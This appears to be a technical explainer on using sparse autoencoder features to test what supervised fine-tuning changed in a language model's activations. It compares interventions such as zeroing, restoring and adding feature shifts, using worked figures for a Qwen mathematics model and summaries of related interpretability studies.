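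| Intervention | Edited vector | Claim it tests |
|---|---|---|
| Zeroing | (1, 3) | The fine-tuned model needs the feature |
| Averaging | (6, 3) | The model needs the feature to vary from token to token |
| Restoring | (4, 3) | The gain depends on the shift |
| Adding the change | (7, 2) | The shift is enough to produce the gain |

Averaging is less disruptive than zeroing because it keeps the feature at a typical level, but it doesn't remove a shift that is the same on every token. Fine-tuning raised feature 1 by 3 on both tokens, and the average of 5 includes that rise. Only restoring and adding use the difference between f′ⱼ and fⱼ, so only they test whether the shift itself produced the gain.

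Zeroing can move a feature further from its old value. On token B, fine-tuning lowered the value of feature 2 from 2 to 1. Zeroing lowers it further to 0, while restoring returns it to 2. According to *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Robustness in Finetuned Reasoning Models*, SFT suppresses some features of the original model. Zeroing has no effect on a feature that SFT has already reduced to 0.

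Restoring takes more computation than zeroing because both models have to run. At each token, the original model runs on the prompt and everything the fine-tuned model has written so far, which gives the old activations. Since both models process the same text, restoring misses any change that acts through the text. For example, once the fine-tuned model has written "Wait", a feature for doubt may fire equally in both models, in which case restoring it on the following tokens changes nothing.

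### A loss larger than the gain

If zeroing the shifted features cut the fine-tuned Qwen model's accuracy on mathematics from 81.3 per cent to a hypothetical 40 per cent, the loss would be 41.3 points. SFT had added only 6.6 points, so undoing it completely would lower accuracy to 74.7 per cent. The other 34.7 points, 84 per cent of the loss, must have another cause.

This calculation uses net figures, and SFT may have taught the model to solve some problems while making it fail others. But the original model failed only 25.3 per cent of the problems, so SFT can't have taught it to solve more than that. Even if SFT taught it to solve all of them, at least 16 per cent of all the problems would be ones that the original model solved and the zeroed model did not.

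For the other two interventions, it makes sense to express the result as a share of the gain:

share undone by restoring = (81.3 − accuracy after restoring) / 6.6

share reproduced by adding = (accuracy after adding − 74.7) / 6.6

*Weight Patching* (2026) uses the same kind of scale when it copies activations from a specialised model into its base model, dividing the change in the base model's score by the gap between the two models. If restoring gave an accuracy of 76.0 per cent and adding gave 77.3, the shift would account for 80 per cent of the gain by the first measure and 39 per cent by the second. That result would make sense if the gain needed both the shift and other changes. If restoring took accuracy below 74.7 per cent, the share would exceed 100 per cent, which would suggest that the edit itself had done some damage.

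A gain of 6.6 points is small enough for noise to matter. With 5,000 problems, the difference between two independent accuracies has a standard error of about 0.8 points, or 12 per cent of the gain. Comparing the models problem by problem would reduce the standard error.

### Experiments that restore or add a change

Researchers have added feature changes to an original model, for example with crosscoders, but no published study appears to have restored the old values of SAE features after SFT. The nearest experiment restores a single direction. Minder, Dumas, Slocum and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, studied models that had learned false facts from synthetic documents. They computed the average difference between the fine-tuned and original activations on the first few tokens of unrelated text. With u as a vector of length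 1 in that direction, they replaced x′ with

x′ + u(u · (x − x′))

Restoring the features' old values made the three small models clearly worse at predicting the fine-tuning documents. The Qwen and Llama models became slightly better on ordinary text, so the edit had removed something specific to the training. As a control, the researchers restored the old values along 64 directions, each the difference between a model's own activations at two random positions in chat text. They didn't use purely random directions because later layers may hardly respond to them. The control had almost no effect on Qwen and Llama. The Gemma result was less clear, because restoring the old value along any direction did some harm. Fine-tuning had probably caused this by moving Gemma's activations a long way.

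This is good evidence that one direction can carry part of what narrow training adds. The finding may not extend to LIMO, since the same researchers found little or no such trace after ordinary chat training and a weaker one after training on a subject area.

Todd, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal*, made the opposite edit, copying values from a fine-tuned model into the original. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on questions such as "What month is four months after June?", which raised its accuracy from 36.3 to 71.9 per cent. Earlier research had found that the model represents the numbers in such questions as positions on circles, and fine-tuning made those circles more regular. Copying the fine-tuned values of the 14 circle dimensions into the original model raised accuracy only to 37.3 per cent, which suggests that the more regular circles explain little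 of the gain. Copying the values along the 16 directions in which the two models differed most recovered most of it.

So the change that mattered was concentrated and carried the skill, but it was not in the directions with an obvious connection to the task. This is a reason not to rely on labels to find the important part of a shift. However, the 16 directions are not SAE features. Todd and colleagues chose them to capture as much of the difference as possible, and a sparse dictionary might need far more features to do the same. They also found that training the model to make the circles more regular, without grading its answers, raised accuracy to 73.3 per cent. Even training aimed at the labelled directions must have improved the model largely through changes elsewhere.

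### Which tokens and layers to restore

Loos and Eberle (2026), in *KV-Cache Patching*, swapped stored information between original and fine-tuned models, using the information that attention reads from earlier tokens. They tested 12 kinds of training on three models. Habits such as answering in German mostly moved with the stored information, so the original model adopted them and the fine-tuned model lost them. Skills such as turning Georgian spelling into phonetic symbols mostly stayed with the fine-tuned weights.

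If LIMO taught a habit of rechecking, much of that habit might depend on how the model processes the prompt, while a new mathematical skill would more likely depend on processing during the answer. Restoring the features first on the prompt alone and then on every token could help distinguish these possibilities. Loos and Eberle used LoRA at one learning rate for their main results, and the fine-tuned models relied less on the stored information when they raised the learning rate or trained all the weights.

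Removing a change and adding it can lead to different conclusions about its importance. *Reversion, Retention, and Semantic Intervention* (2026) tested this with weights instead of activations, in CLIP, a model that links images to text. Fine-tuning raised accuracy on recognising chart patterns from 13.6 to 98.5 per cent. Undoing one group of weight updates reduced accuracy only slightly, yet keeping only that group produced a substantial part of the gain. Presumably, several groups of updates could each produce much of the gain, so none was indispensable. Features may be redundant in the same way. Restoring a feature's old values would then make its shift look unimportant, even if adding that shift to the original model reproduced the skill.

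Editing features at one layer cannot undo changes in later layers. For example, *Sparse autoencoders reveal selective remapping of visual concepts during adaptation* (2024), which also studies CLIP, attributes most of the gain from adaptation to new links between existing features and the task's classes, not to additional features firing. In such a case the features may keep their old values, so restoring them does nothing, while zeroing them ruins performance.

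Restoring the entire activation vector at layer 25 of the Qwen model, on every token, gives an upper limit on the effect of restoring features there. This is equivalent to running the original model up to that layer and the fine-tuned model from there on. If accuracy were still 78 per cent, half of the gain would come from the last few layers, and no feature at layer 25 could account for that half. In *Representational Inertia*, Sharma and Trivedi (2026) found that restoring whole layers usually returned fine-tuned models to their earlier behaviour, but they point out that this doesn't prove the change lies before the restored layer.

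### What the dictionary misses

Early work by Gurnee, described in *Decomposing the Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (2024), found that losing the SAE's reconstruction error raises a model's loss more than adding a random error of the same size. The 2024 study found that these errors are partly predictable. A linear function of the activation vector predicts about half of the error vector and more than 90 per cent of its length, and larger SAEs mostly fail on the same text as smaller ones. *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) cites a result by Gao and colleagues that the errors can degrade a model as much as cutting its pretraining compute to 10 per cent of the original.

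Keeping the error, as all four formulas do, avoids this damage but also leaves in place any changes SFT made to the error. *The Dark Subspace of Fine-Tuning Memorisation* (2026) shows that the error can hold traces of training. The researchers built detectors that judge from a model's activations whether a document was in its fine-tuning data. The detectors did worse on the SAE's reconstruction than on the full activations, but recovered much of the lost signal from the reconstruction error. The error was more informative than the reconstruction in all ten combinations of model and SAE. Recognising a training document is not a mathematical skill, so it remains open how much of a skill the error can hold.

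For a given model, it is easy to measure how much of the change an SAE misses. Summed over all features, the change in activations is

x′ − x = Σ (f′ⱼ − fⱼ)dⱼ + (ε′ − ε)

In the Qwen3-1.7B model that Chen and colleagues fine-tuned, the first term had 1.9 times the squared length of x′ − x and a cosine of 0.32 with it. Treating these averages as if they came from a single token gives

‖ε′ − ε‖² / ‖x′ − x‖² ≈ 1 + 1.9 − 2 × 0.32 × √1.9 ≈ 2.0

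Restoring every feature in that dictionary would therefore leave the activation vector about 1.4 times as far from the original as it would be with no intervention. With such an SAE, restoring the old feature values wouldn't restore the model's old state in any useful sense.

To fix this, a researcher should measure the distance between the edited and original vectors before looking at accuracy. They should also restore the error alone, using x′ + (ε − ε′). If that undoes most of the gain, the dictionary doesn't contain the change that produced it.

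### Activations the model would never produce

Zeroing can create vectors unlike any the later layers received in training, even when the reconstruction is perfect. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* proves this for a simple case. For example, two features can exactly rebuild an activation vector of length 10 when their directions lie 80 degrees to either side of it. Each feature needs an activation of 28.8, and their sideways parts cancel. Zeroing one of them leaves (5, −28.4), a vector that is almost three times as long as the original and points mostly sideways. Checking the original reconstruction would not reveal this problem.

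A penalty on activation size discourages such pairs, but TopK has none. Restoring a feature's old value is safer than zeroing it because restoring changes the feature only by the amount that fine-tuning shifted it. If fine-tuning had lengthened the vector from 10 to 11, restoring one of the two features would move the vector by 2.9, while zeroing it would move the vector by 31.7.

Turning a feature up by an arbitrary amount carries a similar risk. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (2026) reports a small test of strengthening three supposed reasoning features in Gemma 3 12B, one at a time. Accuracy on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, fell from 37.9 per cent to 33.3, 20.2 and 13.6 per cent. Random guessing would score 25 per cent, since each question has four options, so in the two lowest cases the model had probably stopped giving usable answers.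 Adding the change SFT made to a feature on each token avoids choosing a strength.

Setting a feature to its average value instead of zero helps to detect damage from unnatural activations. If zeroing ruins accuracy and averaging does not, either the model needs the feature only at a roughly constant level, or the unnatural value of zero caused the damage. It also helps to report the length of the edited vector and the effect of moving the vector as far as the edit does, but in a direction taken from the model's own activations, as in the false-fact experiment.

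### Testing for general damage

An edit that damages a model's grammar will also damage its performance in mathematics. Researchers usually check for this by measuring loss on ordinary text and accuracy on unrelated tasks, and reading the output also helps. When Loos and Eberle ran models fine-tuned for semantic parsing using stored information from the original models, 17 to 41 per cent of the answers collapsed into repetition, so some of the drop in parsing performance came from a loss of coherence.

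The Qwen model allows a stricter test, because SFT made it worse at engineering. If the shifted features caused SFT's effects, restoring their old values should lower accuracy in competition mathematics and raise it in engineering. General damage could explain the drop in mathematics but not the gain in engineering. In a small example of this pattern, Minder, Slocum and colleagues restored the old values in their false-fact models, and the models improved on ordinary text.

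A recovery in the engineering score wouldn't show whether the features represent knowledge or answer style, because restoring a few formatting features might be enough to raise the score.

### Compensation and redundancy

The problems above mostly make features look more important than they are, but compensation makes them look less important. When an edit removes information at one layer, later layers may recover it from other tokens or rely more on other features, so that accuracy hardly changes. To detect this, a researcher can run the edited model once normally and once with the outputs of the later layers fixed at their unedited values. If the effect is much larger in the second run, the later layers were compensating.

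Cho and colleagues measured a related effect, redundancy within a layer. Their July 2026 study of features for single words and numbers compared zeroing a feature with zeroing random features of similar strength. Zeroing the feature lowered the model's score for that feature's token significantly more in 178 of 208 layers across seven combinations of model and SAE family.

Cho and colleagues then checked how high the token still ranked based on the activation vector at the same layer, and counted it as recovered if its rank number had no more than roughly doubled. With the LlamaScope SAEs for two Llama-based models, 96 to 98 per cent of tokens recovered, compared with only 62 to 71 per cent with the Gemma Scope SAEs for Gemma 2. They interpret high recovery as other features compensating for the missing one. But a token would also count as recovered if the zeroed feature had contributed little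 to its rank, so weak features may explain some of the difference. Either way, zeroing one feature at a time would make features look much less important in the Llama-based models than in Gemma 2.

### One concept in several features

An SAE may split one concept among several features, such as separate features for "equals" in algebra, in code and in ordinary prose. Zeroing one leaves the rest in place. Splitting also affects which features rank among the largest shifts. Suppose SFT raises a concept's activation by 3 on the 30 per cent of tokens where it is active. If a single feature represents the concept, its mean absolute difference is 0.9. If three features each cover a third of those tokens, each has a mean absolute difference of 0.3, and all three might miss the top 100.

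A researcher can check for this by grouping features with similar directions or related meanings and editing each group together. Repeating the experiment with dictionaries of different sizes also helps, because the amount of splitting usually changes with size. If 100 features in a small dictionary and 400 in a large one account for the same share of the gain, the splitting is probably harmless.

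### Layer depth and SAE family

The same kind of feature can have different effects at different depths. Cho and colleagues found that in Gemma 2 2B, zeroing features in the last quarter of the layers lowered the token's score 13 to 30 times as much as zeroing them in the first quarter. Zeroing early features did more damage to processing in later layers. Zhang and colleagues ran their experiment at layer 25 of 28, so repeating it at a middle layer would help show how much of the lost accuracy came from missing words or formatting.

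The results also depend on the choice of SAE. In Gemma 3 1B, zeroing had a significant effect in 9 of 26 layers with the Gemma Scope SAEs and in 18 of 25 with BatchTopK SAEs. Different activation rules don't seem to explain such gaps, because the difference reversed when Cho and colleagues compared SAEs on Gemma 2 2B that differed only in the rule. They suspect that the gaps come from how the SAEs were trained, and recommend repeating any causal test when switching to another SAE family.

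### Do ablations carry over between seeds?

In *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, Li (November 2026) tested whether the result of an ablation changes between SAEs trained from different random seeds. The study used the image models DINOv2 and SigLIP, not language models. Li trained five SAEs in each of three settings, paired each sampled feature with its closest counterpart in the other SAEs, and removed the two separately. Li counted an ablation as carrying over if the two effects on the model's output differed by no more than half the size of the sampled feature's effect.

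| Setting | Active features per token | Ablations that carried over | Features that carried over to all four other SAEs |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2, layer 6 | 552 | 12% | 8% |
| SigLIP, layer 11 | 223 | 41% | 33% |
| DINOv2, layer 11, half as many features | 76 | 70% | 58% |

No ablation carried over when Li used SAEs with random directions or shuffled the pairs. To test whether the second SAE had split a missing feature into several, Li also tried to imitate each ablation with a weighted combination of all the second SAE's features. Among pairs whose directions matched poorly, this succeeded at most 11 times in any setting, out of hundreds or thousands of pairs. Splitting therefore explains few of the failures, and in most cases the second SAE had no equivalent for the missing feature.

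Language models may give different percentages. The Qwen experiment also zeroed sets of features, which could be more stable than single features. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) supports this possibility with evidence that the space spanned by a group of features can recur across seeds even when the individual features do not.

A researcher could test this for SFT without matching features between seeds. They could train five SAEs on the original Qwen model, rank the feature shifts separately in each, and restore each SAE's top 100 features in turn. If all five sets undid a similar share of the gain, the result would be robust even if the sets had few features in common. If the shares ranged from 10 to 80 per cent, the researcher could learn little about the model from one SAE.

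### Ablating features during fine-tuning

All of these tests take place after training. In *Steering Fine-Tuning Generalization with Targeted Concept Ablation*, Casademunt, Juang and colleagues (2025) instead identified SAE features for concepts they did not want the model to use, and ablated them during fine-tuning. Relying on those features then can't lower the loss, so the model has to learn another solution.

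In one task, the training data contained a misleading correlation with gender. Ablating the relevant features eliminated the model's reliance on it, and the model performed well on data without the correlation. In the other task, the model saw two multiple-choice questions and had to learn which one to answer. The method succeeded in 12 of 16 versions. These results show that the features available during SFT can determine what a model learns, even when different solutions fit the training data equally well. However, when Minder, Slocum and colleagues tried the method on models trained on false facts, it did little to remove the traces of narrow training.

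*Sparse Autoencoders enable Robust and Interpretable Fine-tuning of CLIP models* (2026) describes a softer restriction that also redirects learning, a penalty on adding or removing features during fine-tuning. The resulting model kept more of its original features than one trained with an ordinary penalty on the size of the change, and it adapted by giving more weight to those relevant to the task.

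For the Qwen model, zeroing the 100 most shifted features throughout training would test whether SFT needs them. But zeroing might lower the starting accuracy from 74.7 per cent to 40, and training would first have to recover that loss. Holding the features at the original model's values would avoid this, because the model being trained is identical to the original before the first update, so accuracy would still start at 74.7 per cent. If it still rose to about 81 per cent, SFT would not need to shift those features to achieve that gain, even though they shift the most in unrestricted training.
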